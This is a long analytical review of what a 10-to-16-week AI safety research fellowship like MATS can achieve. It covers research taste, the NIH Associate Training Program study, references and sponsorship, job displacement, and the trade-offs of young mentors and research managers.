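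The second change they tested, having each participant's scientific adviser work with the coach, did make a clear difference for faculty. In half the groups, the adviser reviewed an early draft for the coach, came to at least one session and joined one meeting with the coach and the participant. In the other half, adviser and coach never met. Faculty whose adviser and coach worked together had nearly twice the odds of winning a grant. Neither change helped the 96 postdocs, who are closer to fellows in career stage, but they were too few to rule out a modest benefit. A fellowship with both mentors and research managers can copy the arrangement by adding a few meetings. MATS already has something close to it, since its research managers meet most mentors weekly.

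### What fits into 10 to 16 weeks

None of these studies tested a fellowship, so we have to judge which skills fellows could learn from how people learn those skills. In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), sorts skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. People learn a skill by trying something and finding out whether it worked, so they learn skills with quick feedback first. An experiment may give an answer within hours, but it can take months to find out whether the idea behind it was any good.

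| Skill | When a fellow finds out how they did | Within 10 to 16 weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Running and debugging experiments on AI models | Minutes to days | Yes, for someone who can already code |
| Telling a real result from an artefact | Days to weeks | Mostly, if the mentor checks the work closely |
| Writing up a result for other researchers | Days for a mentor's comments, months for peer review | A first full draft |
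| Dropping a direction at the right time | Weeks to months | One or two attempts |
| Choosing a problem worth months of work | Months to years | Not from experience alone |

The last two rows describe what researchers mostly mean by research taste, although Nanda uses the term more broadly, for any judgement call in a project where the answer isn't obvious. He thinks that, talent aside, people mostly learn it, and that it often carries over badly from other fields, which is a problem for programmes that recruit physicists and mathematicians. He also warns that new researchers tend to become confident in their ideas well before those ideas are good.

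If it takes three months to find out whether a research idea was good, a fellow who leaves after twelve weeks has seen one idea through, and one who takes a six-month extension has seen three. A doctoral student could see more than twenty over the median 5.7 years. Real projects are messier, and fellows also learn from watching the rest of their cohort, but the extension is likely to matter more for taste than for anything else in the table.

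A mentor can shorten the wait by telling fellows early on what they would eventually have learned from experience. Nanda compares this to training a model on labelled examples instead of letting it learn by trial and error. He advises people to predict the mentor's answer before asking a question, and to work out why when the prediction is wrong. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Research Taste Exercises* that people list research ideas and have a mentor they respect rate each one. Olah accepts that a rating is less informative than trying the idea, but a person can get ratings on far more ideas than they could try.

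Having a mentor rate a fellow's ideas each week may be the closest a twelve-week programme can come to what Ma and colleagues think happened over years. A fellow who brought ten ideas to each weekly meeting would leave with about 120 ratings. The weakness is that the fellow learns to predict the mentor's ratings, including the mistaken ones. Neither Nanda nor Olah has measured whether the advice works, and Olah says so.

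Feldon and colleagues cite research that partly conflicts with Nanda's view that beginners should master experiments first and worry about choosing questions later. It found that graduate students' skill in experimental design and data analysis did not improve much until they could use the literature well and form testable hypotheses. However, those students had to come up with their own proposals, while a fellow often gets the hypothesis from the mentor. A fellow can therefore become good at experiments on a mentor's question, but such a project won't show whether the fellow could design a study alone.

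In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Some also said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from people who do well under close supervision. The findings are one interviewer's synthesis, and MATS has an interest in them because it seeks funding for a longer programme. But the employers were describing a problem they see directly when they hire.

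### When agents run the experiments

AI agents now write and run many of the experiments that a junior researcher would have done by hand a few years ago. That lowers the value of the skills that are easiest to teach in twelve weeks. The people MATS Research interviewed expected demand for junior staff who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They expected demand for judgement, and for people who can direct AI systems well, to rise.

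They also reported that senior engineers get much more out of these tools than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly and correct it. Junior engineers often accept the work, and someone has to rewrite it later. Senior engineers learned to spot bad code during years of writing and fixing their own. A fellow who hands all the coding to an agent misses that practice, but a fellowship that banned agents would be preparing people for a job that is disappearing.

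Fellows could reasonably write, or at least check line by line, the parts that the conclusion depends on, such as the code that scores a model's answers and the control condition, and leave the rest to an AI agent. Mentors can also plant an error in an agent's results and see whether the fellow finds it. Fellows get feedback on this the same afternoon, so it suits a short programme.

Agents may also speed up part of learning taste. If an agent cuts the time needed to test an idea from three months to three weeks, a fellow can see four ideas succeed or fail in a twelve-week placement instead of one. That helps the fellow learn to judge whether an idea will work. It helps much less with judging whether an idea is worth working on, because fellows learn that from whether other researchers use the result, which takes as long as before. The mentor's weekly hour is then best spent on which ideas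 are worth working on and which of the agent's results to believe, rather than on debugging.

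## Whether a short placement can redirect a career

The workshop that moved women economists to better departments lasted two days, but everyone in it was already an economist. Turning people who would otherwise have done something else into researchers is a bigger change. The best evidence that a placement can do this comes from a programme that many doctors joined because of the Vietnam War.

### The doctors who went to NIH

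In 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, started the Associate Training Program for doctors a few years out of medical school. Trainees spent two or three years doing research under NIH scientists in Bethesda, Maryland. NIH wanted them to choose their own research problems, and it offered evening courses in basic science. The posts counted as military service, so during the Vietnam War doctors with little interest in research applied too. Anthony Fauci, who later ran NIH's infectious-disease institute, recalled that "I came down to the NIH because I didn't have any choice". About a fifth of eligible medical students applied in 1963 and, going by people's recollections, close to 80% in 1971.

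*Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) traced 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975 and got as far as an interview, of whom 1,929 joined and 1,146 did not. The men who did not join are a much better comparison group than doctors in general, because they had also applied and passed a first screen on grades, references and publications. The youngest man was 65 when the data ended in 2017, so the study covers nearly whole careers.

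| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect on those who attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | 15 percentage points |
| Last job was in research | 52% | 30% | 17.5 percentage points |
| Publications after training | 78 | 37 | 67% more |
| Joined the research elite (a Nobel, a national academy or one of two selective awards) | 7.7% | 2.2% | 3 percentage points |

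Azoulay and colleagues describe attendees as twice as likely to take a research-focused post. That figure is an odds ratio (2.17), which is much larger than the ratio of probabilities when an outcome is this common. Of every 100 attendees, 69 went into research, and the study estimates that about 54 of them would have done so anyway. By that estimate, the programme redirected about 15 and made a research job roughly 1.3 times as likely. The remaining 8 points of the raw gap between attendees and non-attendees are a selection effect.

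Fifteen in a hundred is still a lot, especially as many of the men who missed out learned research at universities and hospitals instead. Attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall. The study therefore compares NIH with the ordinary route rather than with no training. Leaving out the 218 non-attendees who started their independent careers straight after hospital training cuts the estimated effect on publications by about a quarter.

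Attendees also went on to do a different kind of research. Among the men who published at all after training, attendees wrote 2.2 times as many basic-science papers as comparable non-attendees, about 1.5 times as many papers connecting laboratory work with disease, and about the same number of ordinary clinical papers. Azoulay and colleagues call this imprinting, meaning that people keep the habits they learned in an intense early job after they leave. They doubt that interviewers could have identified people with a particular gift for connecting the laboratory and the clinic.

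But the interviews were meant to match doctors with laboratories, and a doctor who already liked bench work would have looked for a laboratory that did it. The adjustment accounts for how many NIH institutes each man applied to, but not which ones. Some of the difference in style may therefore reflect tastes the men already had. If the placement caused the rest, a fellow's choice of mentor could shape their research agenda for years, which is good only if the agenda is a good one.

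### What the weighting does and what it assumes

The men who attended looked stronger on paper. More of them had published, held a PhD or belonged to the medical honour society. To deal with this, Azoulay and colleagues used inverse probability weighting, which works in three steps:

1. Estimate each applicant's chance of attending from what the records show about him. The model could draw on 372 variables, mostly indicators for medical schools and hospitals.
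2. Weight each attendee by one divided by his chance of attending, and each non-attendee by one divided by his chance of not attending.
3. Compare the two weighted groups.

Suppose 100 applicants have published and 100 haven't, and NIH takes 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. Among published applicants, 80% of attendees and 70% of non-attendees go into research. Among unpublished applicants, the figures are 50% and 40%. The programme adds 10 percentage points in each group, but overall 84 of 120 attendees (70%) and 38 of 80 non-attendees (47.5%) go into research, a gap of 22.5 points.

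With the weights, each of the 20 published men who didn't attend counts as five people, because most published men attended. Each of the 60 unpublished non-attendees counts as 1.67. Both weighted groups then contain 100 published and 100 unpublished men, and 65% of attendees go into research against 55% of non-attendees, which brings the gap back to 10 points.

The publication figures use a second set of weights to adjust for the fact that doctors in private practice have little reason to publish.

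The method assumes that the interviewers learned nothing useful beyond what is in the records, which nobody can check directly. Azoulay and colleagues offer some reasons to believe it. Donald Fredrickson, who helped to choose trainees, said choosing them was extremely difficult because very few applicants had done any research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel prize, thought he got in because he had studied literature, as his interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. A Texas medical school also had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and they did as well as the other students.

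Azoulay and colleagues also calculated that hidden selection would have to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the selection visible in the records to fully account for the effects on publications, citations, patents and grants.

Differences in career plans are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. An applicant who told his interviewer that he meant to open a private practice presumably had a worse chance of being selected, and he would also have been less likely to go into research wherever he trained. Attendees had applied to 3.9 NIH institutes on average, against 2.9 for the others, which suggests that attendees were keener. The weights adjust for the number of institutes but not for everything else an interviewer could learn about an applicant's plans, so the 15-point estimate is probably somewhat too high.

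The weighting also requires that every type of applicant had some chance of getting a place and some chance of missing out. This doesn't hold at the extremes, because hardly any of the men with the strongest records missed out. When Azoulay and colleagues dropped the applicants with the most extreme weights, the estimated effect on publications fell by a little over a quarter.

### From two years to twelve weeks

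If 54 of every 100 attendees would have gone into research anyway, the programme had 46 left to redirect, and it changed the path of about a third of them. If 80 of every 100 fellows would end up in AI safety without the fellowship, redirecting a third of the other 20 would convert only about seven people.

Nobody knows the true figure for fellowships, but most applicants seem to have chosen AI safety before they apply. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the summer 2026 application form asked people which AI safety courses, programmes and organisations they had been involved with and for how long. MATS also scored how closely each applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering, and a wider analysis of its selection (MATS, 2026) recommends keeping that score as an effective screen that is easy to run. This makes sense for a programme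 that wants committed fellows, but it also removes many of the people whom a fellowship could persuade to take up AI safety.

The NIH data give a rough idea of what happens when fewer people apply under pressure, because the military draft was ending by 1973. For men who applied between 1973 and 1975, the programme raised the chance of a first job in research by 13.5 percentage points, compared with about 17 for earlier applicants. Its effect on the later group's publications was small and not statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues think the most likely reason for these weaker effects is that other institutions had begun to offer good training. A smaller share of reluctant applicants would also produce this pattern, and with only 468 men in the later group, some of the drop may be chance.

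The placements also differ in length. Two years is nearly nine times as long as a twelve-week fellowship and well beyond the longest MATS fellowship, including its extension. Only 12 of the 1,929 NIH attendees stayed a year or less, too few to tell whether they gained anything. Those who stayed two years published 49% more than non-attendees, and those who stayed three years or more published about twice as much. Some of the difference between these two groups is selection, because NIH scientists had two years to decide whom to keep.

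Programmes much shorter than a doctorate can change which degrees people earn. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports a randomised trial of summer programmes at an elite technical university in the United States. The applicants were high-school students who were strong in science and maths, many from groups that are rare in those fields. The trial offered some of them a place on a six-week residential course, a one-week residential course or a series of online meetings. Six years after high school, 52% of the control group had a degree in science, technology, engineering or maths (STEM), compared with 64% of students offered either residential course. The online programme made no clear difference.

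The one-week course did as much as the six-week one, so the students probably didn't benefit mainly from the extra science they learned. Cohodes and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the students attending better colleges, which they got into partly because they had learned how applications work and had aimed higher. They took the courses in the summer before they applied to college. These teenagers already wanted to study STEM, which makes them more like alignment fellows than the NIH doctors were. A few months could be long enough for a fellow who has already decided to work on AI safety but doesn't know how safety organisations hire.

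Surveys often don't distinguish between changing people's career plans and helping those who have already decided. In *Training the next generation of physician researchers*, a survey of former participants in Vanderbilt University's research programme for medical students, 58% said the programme had changed their career goals or had helped to confirm or refine them. That figure doesn't show how many changed their goals. The systematic review *Medical Student Research* has a similar problem. It found that students who had done research in a specialty were 2.7 times as likely to be interested in it, but students tend to pick projects in specialties they already like.

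### Getting a job through someone who knows you

Sponsorship takes little time, so it is the mechanism of doctoral advising most likely to carry over to a fellowship. A doctoral advisor's sponsorship mostly helps with academic posts, because the advisor writes to colleagues who are hiring postdocs. It is less useful to the many students who leave universities. *A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development* (Brandt, Sturzenegger Varvayanis and colleagues, 2021) reports that under a quarter of PhD scientists hold tenured or tenure-track posts, and that many faculty members admit they know too little about career development.

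An alignment fellow's mentor often works at the kind of organisation the fellow wants to join. The mentor can recommend the fellow to a colleague who is hiring that month, and sometimes the mentor is the one hiring.

A reference can help someone even when the job behind it taught them little. Earlier randomised studies had found that summer job programmes for young Americans did little for their later employment, according to J-PAL's *Letters of Recommendation for Youth Employment in the United States*. In *Information Frictions and Skill Signaling in the Youth Labor Market*, Heller and Kessler (2024) randomly chose some of the 43,409 people in New York's summer jobs programme to receive a recommendation letter based on their supervisor's feedback. Everyone had done the work, so any difference came from the letter. It raised employment the following year by 3 percentage points and earnings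 over four years by $1,349, or 4.9%. Heller and Kessler found little sign that the letters made people more confident or more active in looking for work, so employers were probably responding to the information.

In another experiment, by economists at two South African universities, applicants who included a former employer's letter got 61% more callbacks (*The value of reference letters*, 2017).

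In both experiments, employers knew very little about the workers. A fellow with a physics PhD has a fuller record, but a safety organisation can't learn much from it about whether they can do safety research. The employers and funders MATS Research interviewed gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust, and found these more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

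A few employers wanted four-week work trials instead of longer projects. They could screen four or five times as many people, though they would get less research done. Such trials would be useful to employers even if the participants learned nothing.

Mentors seem to learn things about fellows that applications don't reveal. In three MATS cohorts, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. The ratings are imperfect, since mentors who rate a fellow highly on one skill tend to do so on all of them. Still, an employer who talks to the mentor can learn a good deal that isn't on the candidate's CV.

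MATS also has figures on what references do at its own door. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and each could name two referees. An AI system sorted the referees by type. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how often at least one research stream ranked an applicant for a place:

| Type of referee | Ranked, with this type | Ranked, without it |
|---|---|---|
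| AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| University researcher in AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| AI or machine-learning company | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 9.2% |

Of all the reference types, those from AI safety organisations were most strongly associated with a stream ranking the applicant. Part of the gap between applicants with and without one comes from the 412 applicants with no referee on file, only three of whom any stream ranked. Without them, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a safety-organisation reference and 8.9% of the others, so most of the gap remains. But people with such a referee have usually worked in the field already, and the reference may simply reflect that experience. Among the 791 empirical-track applicants who reached the last stage, this type of reference was a weak guide. Someone using it to guess which of two applicants a stream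 had ranked would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

References were a weaker guide to how people then performed. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that in the previous cohort, mentors gave the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. Once MATS took its own review scores into account, having such a referee did not help predict the ratings. The data cover only people who got in, which would hide some of the value of a reference, but they suggest that having the right referee helps people to be chosen more than it shows who will do well.

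A physicist with no contacts in AI safety can't name such a referee, and a first fellowship is one of the few ways to get one. Sponsorship probably helps the physicist more than it helps an applicant who has already worked at a safety organisation.

Getting a place at MATS is itself a signal to employers, who know that it chose about 120 people from 2,200. Someone who won a place and never turned up would have much of that signal without any training. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that signalling explains the NIH results, because a third year was associated with much better outcomes even though it should not have impressed employers any further. Their argument is weaker for alignment fellowships, where each extra month gives the mentor more to tell an employer.

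### Who would otherwise have had the job

A reference that moves one candidate up a shortlist moves another down. When a fellow takes a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled, the job benefits the fellow without benefiting the field. Looking only at the fellow's career can't reveal this displacement.

Competition for jobs can also make a fellowship look better than it is. Suppose 200 people compete for 100 safety jobs and a fellowship admits half of them. Without the fellowship, each half would have got 50 jobs. With it, the fellows get 60 and the others 40. An evaluator who compares the two groups sees a gap of 20 jobs, but the fellows have gained only 10 and the field has gained none. Near-miss applicants are in many ways the natural comparison group, but this problem affects comparisons with them most, because they compete for the same jobs as the fellows.

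The NIH study could have the same flaw, since attendees may have taken research posts that non-attendees wanted. But US medical schools more than doubled their faculty between 1975 and 2005, so there were many new posts to fill.

In AI safety, displacement depends on how employers decide whom to hire. An organisation with three posts and plenty of good applicants will fill them with or without the fellowship, so if it hires a fellow, the field gains only the difference between the fellow and the next candidate. An organisation that will hire anyone who meets a high standard, but can't find enough such people, gains a researcher each time a fellow meets that standard.

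According to interviews by MATS Research, organisations can't take on many juniors even when they have the money, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few. Some of the larger organisations also had limits on headcount. A fellow who takes a closely supervised junior post has therefore probably displaced someone else. The same organisations are short of people who can work alone and supervise others, so a fellow who reaches that level probably adds to the field and also makes room for more juniors. A fellowship that mostly prepares people for closely supervised junior posts could have an excellent placement rate but add very little to the field.

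Even if every fellow takes a job that someone else would have filled, a fellowship may save employers time or find them a slightly better candidate. That is worth paying for, but it is a recruitment service, so a funder could compare its price with what employers would otherwise spend on hiring.

### Arriving sooner

Some fellows would have reached the same kind of job without the fellowship, only later. The fellowship adds the time it saved them, but it may add a whole career for someone who would not otherwise have entered the field.

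Suppose that out of 100 fellows, 10 would never have worked in AI safety without the fellowship and now stay in the field for ten years each. Another 60 would have entered the field anyway but start six months sooner. The first group adds 100 years of work and the second adds 30. A survey a year after the fellowship would show all 70 in safety jobs but couldn't show which group each fellow belonged to.

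The balance changes for someone who expects the next few years of AI development to matter most. If only the next three years count, the 10 converts add 30 years of work, as much as the 60 who arrive early. People who agree on what fellowships do may therefore still disagree about their value because they disagree about how much time is left.

If a programme only speeds people up, the gap between fellows and similar non-fellows opens early and, with enough follow-up, closes as the non-fellows catch up. The gap lasts if the programme converts people. At NIH it lasted, with an estimated effect, averaged over all applicants, of 17 percentage points for the first job and 19 for the last.

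A fellowship saves the most time when it leads someone to skip a doctorate. A fellow who goes straight into a safety job may start five or six years earlier than someone who does a PhD first, but without those years of practice at choosing problems, so the field gets a less experienced researcher sooner. If a fellow starts six months early in a post that someone else would have filled, the fellow's career begins sooner but research does not speed up.

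## Whether young mentors are a weakness

Some fellows become mentors soon after they finish. Nina Panickssery joined MATS as a fellow in summer 2023, then took a research job at Anthropic and has since mentored MATS fellows. Few universities would let someone supervise a doctorate so early in their career.

Being young can make a mentor better in some ways and worse in others. Young mentors often have more time for each fellow because they don't yet run a team. They have usually done similar work recently, so they remember where beginners get stuck. But they have had fewer years to see which research ideas turned out well, so they may be worse at judging new ones. Most studies of doctoral advising record only how long the advisor has been in research, so they don't separate the effects of available time, familiarity with the student's problems, and experience judging research.

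### The students of young mathematicians

Some evidence in favour of young mentors comes from mathematics. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online record of who supervised whom, to study 7,259 protégés who finished their doctorates between 1900 and 1960. They grouped the protégés by how many students their mentor trained over a career: fewer than 3, 3 to 9, or 10 or more. Within each group, they split the protégés into thirds by how long after their mentor's doctorate they graduated.

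Protégés of mentors who trained only one or two students went on to train 37% more students than expected, regardless of when in the mentor's career they graduated. Among protégés of mentors who trained ten or more, those from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

"Expected" needs some explanation. A mathematician's chance of supervising anyone changed a lot over those sixty years, with two world wars and then a large rise in academic funding, so a raw comparison between decades would mislead. Malmgren and his co-authors therefore built a null model, a version of the data in which it makes no difference who taught whom:

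1. Take everyone who graduated in a given year and shuffle them at random among the mentors who had a student graduate that year. Each person keeps their graduation date and the number of students they went on to train.
2. Do this for every year, and repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times.
3. Pick a group, such as protégés whom prolific mentors taught early on. Average the number of students trained by whoever lands in those places in the shuffled versions. That average is the expected number.

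Suppose four people graduate in 1930 and go on to train 12, 6, 2 and 0 students. The average is 5, so under the shuffling any mentor's protégés would be expected to train 5 students on average. If the first two people had young mentors, the protégés of young mentors trained 9 students on average, or 80% more than expected. The pattern also held in a stricter version of the model, which shuffled people only among mentors who had themselves graduated in the same year as each other.

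The shuffling controls for historical changes but not for how students and mentors chose each other. It removes both the effect of teaching and the effect of who chose whom, so a gap between the real and expected numbers could come from either. Malmgren and his co-authors acknowledge this. Ambitious students may seek out a rising mathematician early, while less ambitious ones arrive once the mentor is famous.

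The prolific mentors were also identified in hindsight, since nobody could know in the first third of a career whether a mathematician would train ten students or stop at four. A fellowship that chooses mentors a few years into their careers has the same problem, so it can't count on the 29% applying to the people it picks.

In Akst's news article about the study, *New scientists, better mentors?*, Amaral suggests that successful scientists late in their careers find it hard to relate to a beginner's struggles. He calls this a "mental gap" and thinks such mentors may get better with advanced students as they get worse with new ones. Edward O'Neil, a social scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Akst that people in the last third of a life sciences career often have more time and perspective for developing researchers.

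Another problem is that the study counts only the students whom protégés go on to train. Those counts fit a mixture of two types of mathematician, one training about 10 students on average and the other about 0.5. If 30 of every 100 protégés were of the first type, the 100 would train about 335 students in total. If 43 were, the total would be about 459, or 37% more, even though the average for each type had stayed the same. The 37% in the study could therefore mean only that more protégés got posts in which they could supervise doctorates. As in the other studies that count later students, a fellow who ended up leading a safety team at a company would be counted as zero, the same as one who gave up research.

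A much larger and more recent study, by Hong and colleagues, uses outcomes a little closer to a fellow's. It covers 250,838 people who earned US doctorates between 2006 and 2019. It counts advisors as early-career if they were within ten years of their own doctorate for most of the student's training, and late-career if they were more than twenty years past it. During the doctorate, late-career advisors' students published less than early-career advisors' students, by about 6% of the average output in their field, and their papers got fewer citations, by roughly a quarter of the field average. Early-career advisors' students also had 27.5% higher odds of a US faculty post within five years.

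Late-career advisors did better at passing on contacts. In mathematics and computing, their former students had 24% higher odds of continuing to work with one of the advisor's collaborators without the advisor. This advantage is a form of sponsorship and, like other forms, could carry over to a fellowship.

Hong's early-career advisors were still professors with doctorates, and many had up to ten years of research experience. A mentor who finished a fellowship two years ago would have less experience than almost any of them. *Understanding the Advisor-advisee Relationship via Scholarly Data Analysis* (2020) found that students did best when their advisor had been in research for 10 to 27 years, and explains this by junior advisors' need for time to gain experience. This correlation may partly reflect which students choose which advisors, but it conflicts with Hong's finding about the first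 ten years. Doctoral data therefore don't clearly show how well the least experienced professors advise, let alone people with even less experience.

### A postdoc as well as a professor

Fellowship mentors are often only a few years ahead of their trainees. The nearest equivalent in a university lab is a postdoc. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development*, followed life-science doctoral students who started in autumn 2014, the same intake as in the boot-camp study. As in that study, scorers rated a piece of each student's own research writing every year, but here they did so for four years and on 12 skills. About 35% of the students improved steadily, 13% got worse and then recovered, and 52% stayed flat or declined.

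In the second year, the students also reported who in their lab took part in each of ten activities, such as discussing current ideas in the field or designing experiments. Students whose postdocs joined lab discussions had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily. Having postdocs in the lab made no significant difference by itself, and neither did the professor's part in the lab's work or the amount and quality of the student's contact with faculty.

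Feldon and colleagues describe students with an active postdoc as over four times as likely to improve, but 4.2 is an odds ratio. If 25% of students without an active postdoc improved steadily, that ratio would imply that about 58% of those with one did, or 2.3 times the share. Across the 95% interval, that 58% could be anywhere from 35% to 79%. Scores were also missing for 31% of students in the first year and 57% in the fourth, and the researchers tried 78 predictors in their models. Students weren't assigned to labs at random, and a lab whose postdocs talk to new students may be better run in other ways.

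The finding about professors is easy to over-interpret, because every student in the study had one. The study compares students who had a professor and an active postdoc with students who had a professor but no active postdoc. If nearly all the professors took part in lab discussions, there was little variation from which to detect an effect of their participation. In interviews with 82 of the students, about half described postdocs as valued mentors, most often for hands-on teaching and feedback, which depend on time and closeness to the work.

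So the evidence supports adding a near-peer mentor alongside a senior scientist, but not replacing the senior scientist. For undergraduate placements, *Ten simple rules for running a summer research program* also recommends groups in which the student, a more senior trainee and a professor all deal directly with one another, and cites research in which students gained more from that arrangement. A fellow whose only mentor is two or three years ahead has no equivalent of the professor, and none of these studies tested that arrangement.

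### Who mentors fellows, and for how many hours

MATS describes its mentors by employer and research area, so readers have to work out how young they are from individual careers. It chooses them mostly on the judgement of other researchers. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS expected to take 80 fellows, and 87 people applied to mentor, requesting about 223 fellows in total. Twelve advisors from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and funders rated the applicants whose fields they knew, and the median applicant got four ratings. MATS generally accepted people who averaged 7 out of 10 or more, and took some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. The advisors also recommended how many fellows each mentor should have.

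MATS now selects mentors for about 300 fellows a year, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). A selection committee and advisors evaluate candidate mentors, and MATS judges returning mentors partly by their fellows' ratings and by how the fellows' research and careers turned out. Because mentors pick their own fellows, comparing how much each mentor's fellows changed from their admission scores would be fairer.

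The number of fellows per mentor varies considerably. The summer 2026 plan averages 1.2 fellows per mentor, but several mentors may share one project, so this average doesn't show how many fellows each mentor supervises. In winter 2024–25, the typical fellow shared a mentor with two others. A year earlier, Neel Nanda took ten fellows at once.

Large research groups have a drawback for university trainees. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, compared scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience who trained in the largest quarter of research groups with those who trained in the smallest quarter. In the 1990s, people from large groups were 30% to 40% less likely to go on to train anyone. Those who stayed in academia had more students and more citations than people from small groups. Xing and colleagues suggest that trainees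 in a large group compete for the mentor's attention, although they didn't measure it. Large groups may also recruit more people who never wanted an academic career.

Mentoring ten fellows for twelve weeks is different, because the fellows can help one another and nobody has to wait years for a turn. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest named the other fellows.

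Fellows in the same cohort estimated how long their mentor spent communicating with them each week. The median was two hours and the average was three, so the typical fellow got about 20 hours over ten weeks. In summer 2026, one MATS stream in theoretical research offered an hour alone with the mentor and a two-hour group meeting each week, while one in interpretability offered a weekly hour in a group and other meetings as needed. These figures don't show whether younger mentors give more time. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that one more fellow would have slowed their own projects.

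### What research managers add

MATS tried out research managers in autumn 2023 with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez of Anthropic. A staff member checked in with each fellow every week and sent Perez a report on their progress and obstacles. This worked well enough that MATS offered the service widely in the next cohort. The median fellow in that cohort estimated that it helped them get 10% more done, and mentors gave the same median figure. These are guesses without a comparison group. The more informative result is that 57% of the mentors said they probably would not have spent the time to give the same help themselves.

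A fellow who is stuck also has less reason to hide it from a research manager than from a mentor, because the mentor's opinion affects whether the fellow gets an extension.

Research managers mostly supply time. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* gives each manager 10 to 15 fellows per cohort, with a weekly meeting for each. Even a manager who did nothing else in a 40-hour week could spend only three or four hours on each fellow. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) calls for two to five years' experience, which can be in project management or mentoring rather than research, and lists a PhD as desirable but not required. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 40% of mentors with a research manager thought the manager could use more research experience. A fellow with a young mentor and a research manager may therefore have two people with time to help, neither of whom has long experience of judging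 research.

### Judging research without a long career

People can learn at least some kinds of judgement without a long career. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, asked graduate students, nearly all from five leading US universities, to review one unpublished machine-learning paper each. Of the 134 who sent in a review, the team chose the 52 whose work had impressed everyone who read it. These novices then reviewed for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, with a senior researcher available for questions.

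The senior reviewers who oversaw the conference's papers rated the novices' reviews at 2.26 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.08 for the main pool of about 3,000 reviewers. Supporting all 52 novices took about half of one senior reviewer's workload. The novices needed that support, because many of their first drafts discussed the authors instead of the paper and the organisers had to ask for changes.

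The experiment shows that a test of the skill can find good judges whom a CV would rule out. It doesn't show that students make better judges than professors, because the organisers had tested the novices on the task itself and turned away three in five, while the conference had picked most of the main pool on experience, past reviewing or a recommendation. Finding faults in a finished paper is also much easier than telling which idea deserves three months of work.

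Age is also a poor guide to that skill, because mentors build it by seeing projects through, and some see far more projects than others. Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS, while the more prolific mathematicians in Malmgren's data trained about ten students in a lifetime. At twelve weeks each, 60 fellows come to about 14 years of trainee time, compared with 57 years for ten doctorates at the median US length. So Nanda has watched many more projects start than most professors will, but has seen less of how each turned out, unless the fellows stayed on or kept in touch.

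Fellowships can check what they want from a mentor directly instead of using age as a stand-in:

| What the mentor needs | Who tends to have it | How to check before the fellowship starts |
|---|---|---|
| Time | People with no team to manage and few other fellows | Agree weekly hours, and ask how many others they will supervise that season |
| Closeness to the fellow's problems | People who have run similar experiments in the past year | Ask what they last built or debugged themselves |
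| Experience of judging research | People who have seen many projects through to the end | Have them rate old fellows' research plans, then compare the ratings with what came of each project |

The last check is imperfect, because a good plan can fail if it is carried out badly, and mentors may recognise the famous successes. If the check used 20 or 30 little-known plans, a programme would still learn more from it than from the mentor's age.

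### When there are too few senior people

A fellowship can't always get a senior mentor instead of a young one. The employers MATS Research interviewed have too few senior people to supervise many juniors, so they prefer to hire people who need little supervision. That makes it harder for juniors to get the experience they need to become supervisors.

There can be too few senior mentors even though 87 people applied to mentor about 80 fellows. The applications came from researchers at every level, while the interviews covered employers' needs. A fellow needs only an hour or two a week for one season, and the fellowship pays the stipend and handles the logistics, whereas a junior employee needs supervision for years. The supply of mentors also varies by field. For summer 2023, MATS approached seven researchers in AI governance and strategy, and only one was interested in mentoring.

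If a fellowship accepted only senior mentors and had to halve its intake, it would need to help each fellow twice as much to do the same total good. Nothing in the doctoral evidence suggests that seniority makes that much difference. Young mentors also learn from the work. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort estimated that their mentoring ability had improved by 18% on average. This is also a guess, but even a smaller improvement would help a field that is short of supervisors.

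A fellowship could also spread its senior researchers across more fellows and use them where their experience matters most. A senior researcher with one hour a week has 12 hours over a twelve-week programme, which is enough to meet one fellow weekly or to spend three hours with each of four fellows. Each fellow could have one hour when choosing a project, one at the midpoint when deciding whether to drop it, and one on the draft. The young mentor would handle the weekly meetings.

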